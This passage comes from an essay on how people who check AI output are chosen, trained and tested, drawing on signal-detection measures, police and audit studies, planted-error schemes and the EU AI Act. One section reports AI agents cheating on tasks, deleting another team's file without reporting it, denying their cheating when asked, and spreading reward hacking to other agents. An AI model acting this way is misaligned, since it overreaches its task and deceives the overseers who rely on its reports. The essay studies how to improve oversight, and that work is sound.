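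A perceptive reviewer may dislike an AI because she notices more of its mistakes, as may have happened in the face experiment by Pearson and colleagues. Poor reviewers may also grow to dislike it if nobody tells them which of their flags were right.

The reviewers in the background section show how this could happen. The AI is wrong 5% of the time, but the neutral reviewer flags 25% of its outputs as wrong. The less perceptive reviewer flags 33%, so she would have a worse opinion of the AI than the neutral reviewer. The suspicious reviewer flags 43%. If her bad impression of the AI then leads her to flag even more, her hostility will seem increasingly justified to her, although the AI hasn't changed.

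Feedback can break this cycle. The curl team investigates each report and usually learns whether the flaw is real, which may be why its opinion of AI-assisted reports recovered so quickly. By contrast, a doctor who discards a drafted message may never find out whether it was good enough to send.

### Overload without hostility

Curl's later experience helps separate dislike from workload, because the reports improved while the work grew. The project received about two reports a week in 2025 and more than one a day by May 2026. If each report took three people half an hour, the weekly review time rose from 3 hours to more than 10, while the time spent per genuine vulnerability fell from about 30 hours to 10. These figures are minimums, and they leave out the work of fixing the flaws, which also grew.

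Stenberg wrote in May that the pressure was greater than ever and that his wife had become worried about his working hours. Reports he considered good were exhausting him. *curl on OSS-Scanner* also describes how the team now requires more before it calls something a low-severity vulnerability, and treats more of the unlikely cases as ordinary bugs. Stenberg attributes this change to overload and to the large number of flaws that would hardly ever matter in practice, though an outsider who saw only that the team rejected AI's claims more readily might suspect growing hostility. A heavy workload can make a reviewer stricter even while her opinion of the AI improves.

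The stricter standard also makes the confirmation rates hard to compare over time. The team accepted 11% of Anthropic's findings as vulnerabilities, but might have accepted more under the old rules. We can learn little about the AI or the reviewers from this rate alone.

In the other cases too, reviewers' feelings are hard to separate from their circumstances. Doctors who ignore AI drafts may be short of time or have good reason to find the drafts useless. The graders were using an unfamiliar AI and also faced an impossible deadline. Experience predicted who resisted wrong advice in the medical studies, and programming skill predicted who caught silent defects. But the one study here that also measured attitudes included too few doctors who resisted to rule out a modest effect of trust.

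Curl could provide a better test. Since 26 October 2026 it has handled reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so outsiders can see which ones the team rejects. Independent experts could reassess a sample of the reports, without knowing the team's verdicts, to estimate misses and false flags. If the maintainers also recorded their mood and workload each week, researchers could see whether their judgement got worse when they were angry or only when they were busy.

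## Should monitors be chosen by how they feel about AI?

An organisation that hires people to check AI could prefer sceptics, prefer people with no strong feelings, mix the two, or ignore attitudes and test how well each applicant tells good output from bad. The case for sceptics rests mainly on two experiments. Beck and colleagues found that sceptics missed fewer errors, and Pearson and colleagues found that people with more worries about AI had a higher d′. Neither study shows what would happen if an employer hired for scepticism. Some evidence comes from police forces and audit firms, which have long wanted people who don't simply take a suspect's or a manager's word.

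### Detectives who expect guilt

Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, showed 44 police investigators videos of eight men denying a crime, four of whom were guilty. Two groups of 20 students also took part, one of them after training in interrogation techniques. Participants with more training and experience called more of the suspects liars. The investigators were more confident than the students but no better at telling liars from honest men. Training and experience seem to have shifted the criterion without changing d′.

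A second study suggests that these investigators expect guilt rather than lies. For *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) recorded prison inmates confessing to the crime that had put them in prison and to one they hadn't committed. 57 investigators and 61 students judged ten of the confessions, half of which were true.

| | Students | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
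| False confessions rejected | 54% | 33% |
| True confessions rejected | 37% | 36% |
| Correct judgements overall | 59% | 48% |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 6.2 | 7.4 |

The investigators accepted two-thirds of the false confessions, and their accuracy was about what they would have achieved by chance. Their suspicion of the suspects made them too trusting of anything that pointed to guilt. An overseer who is hostile to AI could make the same mistake. She may question an AI agent's report that it finished a task properly, but if another program alerts her that the agent cheated, she may accept the alert without checking it.

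The investigators may have done badly because most confessions they hear at work are true. Kassin and colleagues therefore told 20 other investigators that half of the confessions were false. These investigators judged 52% of the confessions to be true, compared with about 66% for those who watched the same videos without being told. But they were right only 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and were still more confident than students.

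This is a good argument against hiring people for their suspicion. One sentence about the error rate changed how readily the investigators believed a confession, but it couldn't teach them to recognise a false one. If an employer can change a reviewer's criterion that easily, they should hire for d′, which is much harder to improve afterwards. However, the evidence comes from a small group, and Peters and Scharlau's sceptical instruction barely changed how readily participants rejected an AI's advice. Giving people an actual error rate may work better than general advice to be careful.

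The comparison with AI also has limits. Police training often teaches people to look for signs such as slouching and averted eyes, which research doesn't link to lying. Participants in the confession study were more accurate when they only heard the recordings (59%) than when they also saw the speaker (48%). Someone who reviews AI output can often check the work itself instead of studying a face, for example by recounting a student's marks or running the code. If suspicion leads her to make a useful extra check, it could raise her d′. But most programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study made extra checks, and many looked for the wrong problem.

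### Should an auditor assume the worst?

Auditors disagree about what kind of scepticism they need. An auditor who practises "neutrality" neither believes nor disbelieves the client's managers, while one who applies "presumptive doubt" assumes some dishonesty until the evidence suggests otherwise. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Can you doubt and distrust and still do your job?*, audits relied on explicit trust in management until the late 1930s, and the profession has since moved to "trust but verify", then to neutrality, and then toward presumptive doubt.

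Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, compared the two approaches in an experiment with 96 auditors at a large Dutch firm. One questionnaire measured neutral scepticism, which includes a questioning mind and a willingness to suspend judgement, and the other measured how little the auditors trusted people in general. Distrust predicted sceptical judgements better than neutral scepticism did, particularly when the client's control environment made the audit riskier. Since auditing standards call for more scepticism in such cases, Quadackers and colleagues favour presumptive doubt and think their findings have implications for whom firms recruit.

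This result doesn't settle whom to recruit, because the study measured how sceptical the auditors' judgements were, not how many real misstatements they found. It is not very surprising that distrustful people make distrustful judgements. Presumptive doubt could be just a lower threshold for suspicion, which may well be right for a risky client but would waste a lot of time on an honest one with good records.

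An auditor's disposition also only weakly predicts how she behaves at work. *Trust and Professional Skepticism in the Relationship between Auditors and Clients* (Aschauer, Fink and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies in which naturally sceptical auditors behaved only moderately more sceptically than others, or no more so. Budgets, client pressure, expertise and the example of senior staff seem to matter more. Experience doesn't reliably predict scepticism either. *Rank, Firm Culture, and Professional Skepticism* (2019) cites some studies in which experienced auditors were more sceptical and others in which they were less so.

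### When auditors get to know the client

Even a well-chosen auditor may stop questioning a client's managers once she comes to trust them. Regulators worry about this, and it is one reason for rotating auditors. The European Union, for example, generally makes listed companies change their audit firm after ten years.

Aschauer and colleagues doubt that keeping auditors and clients apart does much good. They surveyed 233 pairs of auditors and managers in Germany and asked the auditors about "identification-based" trust, roughly the belief that the manager is well-intentioned and shares the auditor's principles. Managers whose auditors trusted them more also rated those auditors as more sceptical. This fits the model Peters and Scharlau favour, in which a person can be high on both trust and distrust.

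The study by Aschauer and colleagues is only weak evidence against rotation, because it used managers' ratings of how sceptical their auditors seemed and did not count the problems the auditors missed. A manager may give a generous rating to an auditor he is on good terms with, or an auditor may trust a manager because thorough checks of the accounts found nothing wrong. The paper also cites earlier studies in which trust reduced scepticism.

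Auditing is a poor comparison for someone who only checks an AI's output. A manager can lie to an auditor, befriend her and influence whether her firm keeps the contract. An AI system may deceive or charm its reviewer, but it usually has no say over her job, although the company that built it might. Auditing is therefore a closer match for outsiders who check an AI developer's claims about its own models.

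Such evaluators could learn more by working inside the company, which should improve their judgement. But they would work alongside the people whose claims they were checking, and might come to adopt their views.

Choosing evaluators who start out sceptical of the company wouldn't prevent friendships from forming later. Rotating evaluators would help, but it would send away people who have just learned how the company works. Replacing a few at a time would lose less knowledge, since each newcomer could learn from colleagues who had been there longer.

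### How suspicious should a monitor be?

The right level of suspicion depends on how often the AI goes wrong and how much harm results when a monitor misses it. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measured how often agents built on 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, and the models differed widely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

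The table applies the break-even formula from the background section to some of these rates. The last column shows how many times worse than a false flag a missed cheat must be before the suspicious reviewer is a better choice than the lenient one.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Break-even cost of a miss, in false flags |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 124 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 23 |
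| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 11.5 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 4.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.59 |

If a company replaced the lenient reviewer with the suspicious one for 1,000 runs, it would catch about 2 more cheats and get 293 more false flags with GPT-6.2 Astra. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it would catch 186 more cheats and get 110 more false flags. The switch is easy to justify with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but with GPT-6.2 Astra it makes sense only if a missed cheat could do serious damage, for instance if the agent could delete a hospital's records.

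These rates come from 25 test scenarios, and agents may cheat more or less often in a particular company's work. Faisal reports a measured rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The break-even point could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 82 false flags, so a company using this model wouldn't know exactly how suspicious its reviewers should be. It also couldn't rely on asking the model whether it had cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

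The rate of cheating can also change during the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments on networks of 256 AI agents, in which 44% of agents with a neighbour that had cheated also cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The break-even point is 49 false flags at the lower rate and about 1.3 at the higher one. No reviewer's general attitude to AI will suit both rates, but a reviewer who knows that cheating has started nearby can lower her threshold for flagging.

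Vaid's experiments also suggest that missing one cheat can lead to more. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 34% who still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. If cheating spreads like this among the agents a company uses, its reviewers should be more suspicious than the error rate alone would justify.

### Would a mixed team do better?

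We can test whether pairing a sceptic with an enthusiast is a sensible compromise with the reviewers from the background section, who check 1,000 outputs containing 50 errors. The lenient, neutral and suspicious reviewers all have a d′ of 1.5. We assume for now that the reviewers in each pair judge independently, so one reviewer's mistake on an output doesn't make the other's more likely.

| Pair | Rule | Errors caught (of 50) | False flags (of 950) |
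|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient and suspicious | Either flag counts | 48 | 441 |
| Two neutral | Either flag counts | 47 | 382 |
| Lenient and suspicious | Both must flag | 27 | 40 |
| Two neutral | Both must flag | 30 | 49 |

Mixing attitudes gains nothing here. If one reviewer's flag is enough, the mixed pair catches slightly more errors than the neutral pair but raises 59 more false flags. The neutral pair could catch as many errors by flagging slightly more readily, and would then raise only about 413 false flags in total. If both reviewers must flag, the neutral pair catches about three more errors than the mixed pair and raises about nine more false flags, which is a good trade in most jobs.

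A second reviewer of any kind may add less than one would hope. The suspicious reviewer working alone catches 45 errors and raises 381 false flags. Two neutral reviewers together catch fewer than three more errors than that, raise almost the same number of false flags, and cost twice as much to employ.

Real colleagues also tend to miss the same errors, so the table overstates how well both pairs would do. In the extreme case, both reviewers in a pair get exactly the same impression from every output. The lenient reviewer then never flags anything the suspicious one has let through, so the mixed pair does no better than the suspicious reviewer alone.

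A second person helps most when she misses different errors from the first. Suppose half of the 50 errors are misread numbers and half are misapplied definitions. Two generalists who each catch 70% of both kinds would together miss 4 or 5 errors. Now suppose each specialises in a different kind, catching 90% of it and 50% of the other. Each would still catch 70% overall, but together they would miss only 2 or 3.

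Beck and colleagues advise organisations to recruit diverse reviewers. That is good advice if the reviewers differ in what they know and what they check. Participants in their experiment missed most of the errors that required them to apply definitions, and a second person who didn't know the definitions would add little, whatever she thought of AI. People with different attitudes might sometimes also know different things. An enthusiast may know from daily use where chatbots go wrong, while a sceptic may be quicker to look for unfair treatment. An organisation can test this by giving an enthusiast and a sceptic the same outputs and comparing which errors each misses.

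### Testing applicants instead of asking them

Answers to a questionnaire about AI are easy to fake. Anyone applying for a job as a sceptical reviewer can guess how to respond to "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Beck and colleagues could hide the link between their questions and the task that followed, but an employer can hardly do so. Implicit tests are harder to fake, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that psychologists still debate how well such tests predict behaviour, and regard it as an open question whether anyone will develop a standard test for automation bias.

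Even if applicants answered honestly, their answers would be a poor guide to how well a particular applicant would review. Suppose two applicants have neutral cut-offs, one with a d′ of 1.5 and the other with a d′ of 1.0. If the standard deviation of d′ among applicants is 0.5 and its correlation with scepticism is 0.2, the better reviewer would be the more sceptical of the two only about 56% of the time, or 62% with a correlation of 0.4. Both correlations are guesses, since the experiments so far don't establish the real one.

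A practical test is a far better way to choose monitors than asking how they feel about AI. If two applicants each check 100 outputs, half of them wrong, the better reviewer will get the higher d′, a measure of how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones, about 90% of the time. The test should use the kind of material she would see at work, because someone who is good at spotting AI-generated faces may be bad at spotting errors in invoices. The employer shouldn't use the test to set how suspicious she should be on the job, because an applicant who knows that half of the outputs are wrong will flag more readily than she would with an AI that is nearly always right. She may also concentrate harder during an hour-long test than on a normal workday, so the employer should keep measuring her performance after hiring her, for instance by planting known errors in the outputs she checks.

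Choosing people by attitude can also be unfair. Novotny and colleagues found that people with more digital competency tended to view AI more favourably, so preferring sceptics could exclude some of the applicants with the most relevant skills. Preferring enthusiasts might be worse, because a company that wants its product approved quickly could use an attitude test to keep out anyone likely to object, while claiming to select for motivation.

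An employer has good reason to ask about an applicant's intentions. Langer and colleagues adopt from earlier work several conditions for effective oversight, one of which is that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Someone who wants the system to fail, or who owns shares in the company that sells it, has a motive to misreport what she finds, while someone who merely dislikes AI may not.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

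The AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between the companies that develop them (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, which includes being able to stop them or override their output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority" and to give them the support they need. Article 26 doesn't require these people to have any particular attitude toward AI. A deployer could use a test of error detection as evidence of their competence.

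The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act names no other psychological bias, such as algorithm aversion, and that its legislative history doesn't explain why. They warn that a provider might try to comply by making overseers doubt the system's output, for example with notices about its unreliability. The deployer would then pay for unnecessary corrections, which could also harm people whom the AI had assessed correctly.

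They also suggest a possible justification for the imbalance, which is that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to letting a machine effectively decide. This is a defensible choice about who should have power, but false flags still do harm, as when an applicant loses a job because an overseer wrongly overruled the AI.

Enforcing the awareness requirement will be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision rarely proves bias, because an overseer can accept a wrong output for many reasons. They suggest that experts could check the records the Act requires, including when an overseer made her decisions, for signs that she wasn't paying attention. Specialists at the seminar Langer and colleagues describe proposed measuring oversight by whether people detect and override wrong outputs. To catch aversion too, an organisation would have to count how often overseers override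 correct ones.

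## Which training and working arrangements protect the quality of checking?

Employers can try to improve the work of even good monitors by warning them about the AI, training them, changing the order of their steps or testing them on the job. Any of these might raise d′, making monitors better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or might only shift c, making them flag more or fewer outputs, right and wrong alike. Researchers often report only how many of the AI's errors people caught, but several have published enough figures to calculate both d′ and c.

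### Warnings about errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments with an invented medical test. Participants saw tissue samples of dark and light cells and used the more common colour to decide whether the patient had a disease. A supposed AI gave a verdict on each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all with the same 60:40 mix of colours.

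In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives d′ and c calculated from the group averages. Its "correct advice" column covers only samples with the reverse mix of colours, which should be about as hard as the samples the AI got wrong.

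| Experiment | Group | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No information | 71% | 5% | 2.2 | +0.5 |
| First | "20% wrong" | 87% | 7% | 2.6 | +0.2 |
| Second | No warning | 70% | 6% | 2.1 | +0.5 |
| Second | General warning | 83% | 6% | 2.5 | +0.3 |
| Third | No warning | 65% | 3% | 2.3 | +0.7 |
| Third | General warning | 68% | 5% | 2.1 | +0.6 |

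In the first two experiments, the warned groups rejected more wrong advice and hardly any more correct advice, so they seem to have become better at telling the two apart. In the third experiment, the same warning as in the second had almost no benefit while the AI was on. People in that experiment who worked without the AI misclassified only 4% of the samples on which the AI misled the others. Measured against their error rate, the warning removed about a tenth of the extra errors the AI caused.

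The gains in the first two experiments may also depend on the AI always making the same mistake, whereas errors in real work usually vary more. A participant who noticed the mistake once could avoid it every time. Scores varied so widely that some participants probably did this while others followed the AI throughout.

Vicente and Matute recommend telling people how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. Their evidence is thin, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly when compared directly. Knowing how often an AI errs is also not enough to know which outputs to doubt. The students who had read nothing about accuracy made the best guess at the AI's error rate (22%, when it was really 17%), yet they followed its wrong advice most often.

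Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an older experiment in which students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Yet when its instructions contradicted the gauges, they followed the aid an average of 3.9 times out of six, and only one student never did.

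Warnings can also lead to more checking without better decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, most of them students, to pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. They used a dashboard that rated the applicants, with three mistakes planted in the ratings for each job. For the first job, participants warned that such systems make errors opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the control group. They picked an average of 4.4 of the five right applicants, compared with 4.1. For the second job, the control group picked very slightly better. The difference in correct picks was not significant for either job.

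The warned group nevertheless rated its own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.7. This is worrying because a manager who asked monitors whether the warning had helped would hear that it had. However, the task was easy, which left little room to improve on the control group.

### Courses in AI literacy

Brief training can make people more suspicious of AI answers without making them better at spotting the wrong ones. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian students in their final year of school eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four right and four wrong. Nineteen students, chosen at random, had first read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly. The others had read only a general introduction. The last two rows of the table are calculated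 from the published rates.

| | General introduction | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Correct answers rejected | 19% | 37% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | +0.51 | +0.15 |

The text made students more likely to reject ChatGPT's answers, but most of the additional answers they rejected were correct. With so few students, the fall in d′ could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that d′ rose. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who skimmed the text in under 30 seconds, which should have made the text look more effective than it was.

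Thinking for longer had a similar effect. Students who spent more time on wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who spent more time on correct answers also rejected more of them. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance on AI, so their result may not hold for every text or group. The extra reading took only about three and a half minutes.

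A longer course with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French secondary school. Pupils learned why chatbots make mistakes, discussed faulty answers, and practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer and improving questions that didn't. Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out something important.

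Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete questions, compared with 67% in the control group. Their average d′ for telling complete questions from incomplete ones was 0.53, against 0.28, but the difference was not significant. Clerc and colleagues also report no difference in response bias. They measured bias with β, the ratio of the two bell curves' heights at the cut-off. When d′ is small, the curves nearly coincide, so β stays close to 1 wherever the cut-off is. The published acceptance rates imply that c fell from about +0.6 to +0.3, so the workshop probably made pupils more willing to reject questions.

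The pupils' verdicts on the chatbot's answers are more relevant to oversight. Incomplete questions usually got poor answers, and both groups were rightly more likely to call an answer correct if it came from a complete question. The odds ratio for this difference was about two and a half times as large among pupils from the workshop. A general increase in suspicion would have left the ratio roughly unchanged, so this is the best evidence that training can improve judgement. The workshop pupils also asked a follow-up question after 59% of the incomplete questions they had accepted, compared with 28% in the control group.

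This evidence also has weaknesses. Classes attended according to the school's timetable rather than by random assignment, and 27 pupils who had attended missed the test. Nobody knows whether the benefit lasted beyond the week.

The workshop barely changed how pupils felt about AI. Their answers to a questionnaire about AI were also unrelated to how well they solved the problems (correlation 0.01). The workshop study did not replicate an earlier finding, described by Clerc and colleagues, that pupils with more positive attitudes were worse at telling good questions from poor ones. Training may therefore improve checking without making anyone like AI less.

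### Practice with failures

An employer can let monitors experience an AI's failures during training rather than just telling them that it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some encountered faults that triggered no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

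Those who had experienced the alarm failing to sound monitored the process more closely afterwards and overlooked fewer faults. But they still trusted the system's diagnoses as much as the others did, checking them no more carefully and following wrong ones just as often. Likewise, a radiologist who practises on bleeds that an AI tool missed may be no better prepared for one that it falsely reports.

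Reviewers may miss fewer faults because they look at the evidence more often, even if they are no better at recognising a fault. Looking more often also raises their measured d′, as the earlier example of the reviewer who checked only half of the outputs illustrates. This is still a real gain for their employer.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They may still reduce it. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation study in which people who had learned about automation bias and were told to verify the system's output did better than people who were only prompted to verify it. Adding a second crew member did not help.

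The closest recent equivalent is a study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Programmers fixed more of an AI agent's hidden defects after seeing how well their first solutions had worked, though practice may have contributed to the improvement.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Monitors usually see the AI's answer first and then confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues reversed this order for half of their participants in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read testimony about three criminal cases and rated the probability of each defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI gave the right verdict in the first two cases and the opposite of what the testimony suggested in the third. The table shows the results for the third case.

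| | Judged first | Saw the AI's verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct | 49 of 74 (66%) | 28 of 76 (37%) |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's verdict | 32 of 74 (43%) | 26 of 76 (34%) |
| Kept the AI's wrong verdict | 10 of 74 (14%) | 15 of 76 (20%) |

People who judged cases before seeing the AI's answer were much more accurate at first, but lost most of that advantage once they saw it. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, first judgements were again closer to the testimony. After seeing the AI's verdict, only 31% of those who had judged first were right about all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

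Very few participants accepted the AI's wrong verdict. In the first experiment, at least 80% of each group changed it, which would count as catching the error. But nearly half of the participants changed it to "medium", which was also wrong. A study that recorded only whether participants flagged an error would have missed these wrong corrections, which matter wherever the overseer also decides what replaces the AI's output.

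People who judge a case before seeing the AI's verdict avoid being misled by it, but they also lose its help when it is right. In the first experiment, 63% of those who saw the verdict first correctly judged both cases that the AI got right, compared with 35% of those who judged alone. There was no such benefit in the second experiment.

An employer could keep the benefit of a monitor's independent judgement by not letting her revise it. She would record her answer without seeing the AI's, software would compare the two, and someone else would investigate any disagreement. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the AI gives a second opinion and a human auditor or committee settles disputes.

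In the earlier face-matching example, this would expose three-quarters of the AI's errors. But the person and the AI would disagree on about 28% of the pairs, so the investigator would have a lot to check, and the AI would usually be right.

Under this arrangement, the monitor doesn't see the AI's answer, so she can't go easy on it because she is fond of the AI, or reject it out of spite. Her feelings could still affect how hard she works, but not her criterion for flagging the AI's output, because she no longer does the flagging.

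The drawback is that she has to do the whole task herself. The graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops tried this and soon ran out of time. A busy organisation could use it for a random sample of outputs or for the decisions that could do the most harm.

### Accountability and pay

People might check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in which participants made fewer automation bias errors when the researchers held them responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

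They did not find this in their own experiment on choosing job applicants. One group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to explain it afterwards. Its members said they felt more responsible than the control group, but they didn't check significantly more or choose better.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulator made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but this finding comes from an analysis done after the fact. Those pilots may simply have been more careful people.

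Differences in what monitors are held accountable for could explain some of the conflict. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which people performed better when they were accountable for how they reached a decision, but not when they were accountable only for its outcome. They also note that people in experiments tend to expect to be evaluated, so telling them that they will be may have little effect.

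Accountability can also shift the criterion. A monitor who has to justify every override will probably override less, just as people in the emissions-table experiment flagged less when they had to type in a correction. If she has to answer only for errors she misses, she has an incentive to flag anything doubtful. An employer could avoid encouraging too much or too little flagging by asking her to explain a random sample of her decisions, including outputs she accepted, and by assessing how she checked them.

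Money seems to help only a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which people could consult an AI that was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy raised their share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, but people without the AI got 27% right. In the emissions-table experiment, a bonus made no meaningful difference.

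### Planting errors and giving feedback

In most review work, nobody knows how many errors a monitor has missed. Airports have a partial solution to this problem, called threat image projection. It works as follows:

1. Security staff build up a library of X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs.
2. From time to time, software inserts one of these images into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag.
3. The screener, who doesn't know which bags have been altered, decides whether to flag the bag as usual.
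4. A message then tells her that the threat was artificial and whether she caught it.
5. The software records the result, and supervisors follow each screener's detection rate over time.

A company could do the same with AI output, for example by changing a figure in a summary or planting a known defect in code. It would have to remove each planted error as soon as the monitor had decided, so that nobody acted on it. Kupfer and colleagues suggest deliberately programming errors into such systems and pointing out the ones that people overlook, but they didn't test this.

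With planted errors alone, the manager can measure only the hit rate. To calculate d′ and c, she also needs outputs that experts have confirmed to be correct, so that she can count false flags. Suppose a monitor reviews 6,000 outputs in a quarter, including 50 planted errors and 50 confirmed correct outputs. The first row of the table shows the monitor's initial results, and the other rows show three ways they might change.

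| | Planted errors flagged (of 50) | Correct outputs flagged (of 50) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 39 | 11 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Drift toward leniency | 30 | 5 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Drift toward suspicion | 45 | 20 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Loss of discrimination | 30 | 15 | 0.8 | +0.1 |

From the hit rate and false-flag rate in each row (78% and 22% in the first quarter), the manager can calculate d′ and c with the formulas in the background section. (If a monitor flags all or none of the outputs in a column, z is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a flag to each count and one output to each total.)

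The monitor catches 30 planted errors in both the second and fourth rows, but the two cases call for different responses. The lenient monitor can still spot errors as well as before and may need only a reminder of the harm that missed errors can do. The other monitor has become worse at spotting them. She may be tired, overworked or facing a new kind of error, and telling her to flag more would mostly produce false flags.

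With 50 outputs of each kind, the margin of error is roughly 0.55 either way for d′ and 0.3 for c, so small changes mean little. The manager should look for a shift that lasts, and compare the monitor with colleagues who reviewed similar material, because if everyone becomes more suspicious at once, the AI may have got worse.

### How planted errors can mislead

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In the emissions-table experiment, people caught 82% of misspelt values but only 31% of errors that required them to apply definitions. A company that planted only misspelt values would estimate a hit rate of 82%, but if half of the AI's real errors were of the other kind, the true rate would be about 57%. Monitors may also learn to recognise planted errors by something like a slightly different format, which would improve their scores without making them better at finding real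 errors.

Planting errors also changes the error rate. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time makes 60 errors in 6,000 outputs, so adding 50 nearly doubles them. People tend to miss fewer errors when errors are more common, as in the research on mismatched faces. The monitor's measured criterion may therefore be lower than it would be without the test. A company can limit this problem by planting errors less often, but it will then take longer to get a reliable estimate.

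Feedback can also bias monitors. If a monitor hears only about the planted errors she missed, she learns to avoid criticism by flagging more. She needs to hear about her false flags as often as her misses. She should also find out soon which errors were planted, or she may come to dislike the AI for mistakes it never made.

Finally, the planted errors determine what monitors practise. Bahner and colleagues' participants improved only at the kind of failure they had experienced, so a company should plant a variety of errors, based on ones its own AI has made. It should also compare the results with real errors found later. If a monitor catches nearly all the planted errors but customers keep finding others, the test is probably measuring the wrong thing.

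### Countering fondness and hostility

Fondness for an AI seems mainly to make people more willing to accept its output. Warnings, practice with failures and feedback on missed errors could all counteract this. Rotating the people who monitor a system might also limit attachment, but it means losing their knowledge of that system. None of these measures helps an operator who recognises a fault but can't bring herself to switch the system off. A clear rule about when to switch it off, with regular drills in following it, seems more promising in that case.

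Most of these measures could make a hostile monitor worse at checking. She already expects errors, and a text like Puppart and Aru's might only lead her to reject more correct outputs. She would probably benefit more from seeing sound outputs that she rejected, and from hearing the AI's error rate if it is very low. Feedback on both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs suits fond and hostile monitors alike, as does recording a judgement before seeing the AI's. The employer can use both measures without knowing how anyone feels.

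These conclusions are inferred from how the measures work on people in general. None of the experiments on warnings, training, the order of work or accountability compared the effects on people who were fond of an AI with the effects on people who disliked it. Vicente and Matute came closest by asking participants how much they trusted AI in healthcare. Those who trusted it more followed more of the AI's wrong advice, with correlations of about 0.4. But the researchers asked only after the task, and they don't report whether the warning worked better for these participants than for those who trusted AI less.
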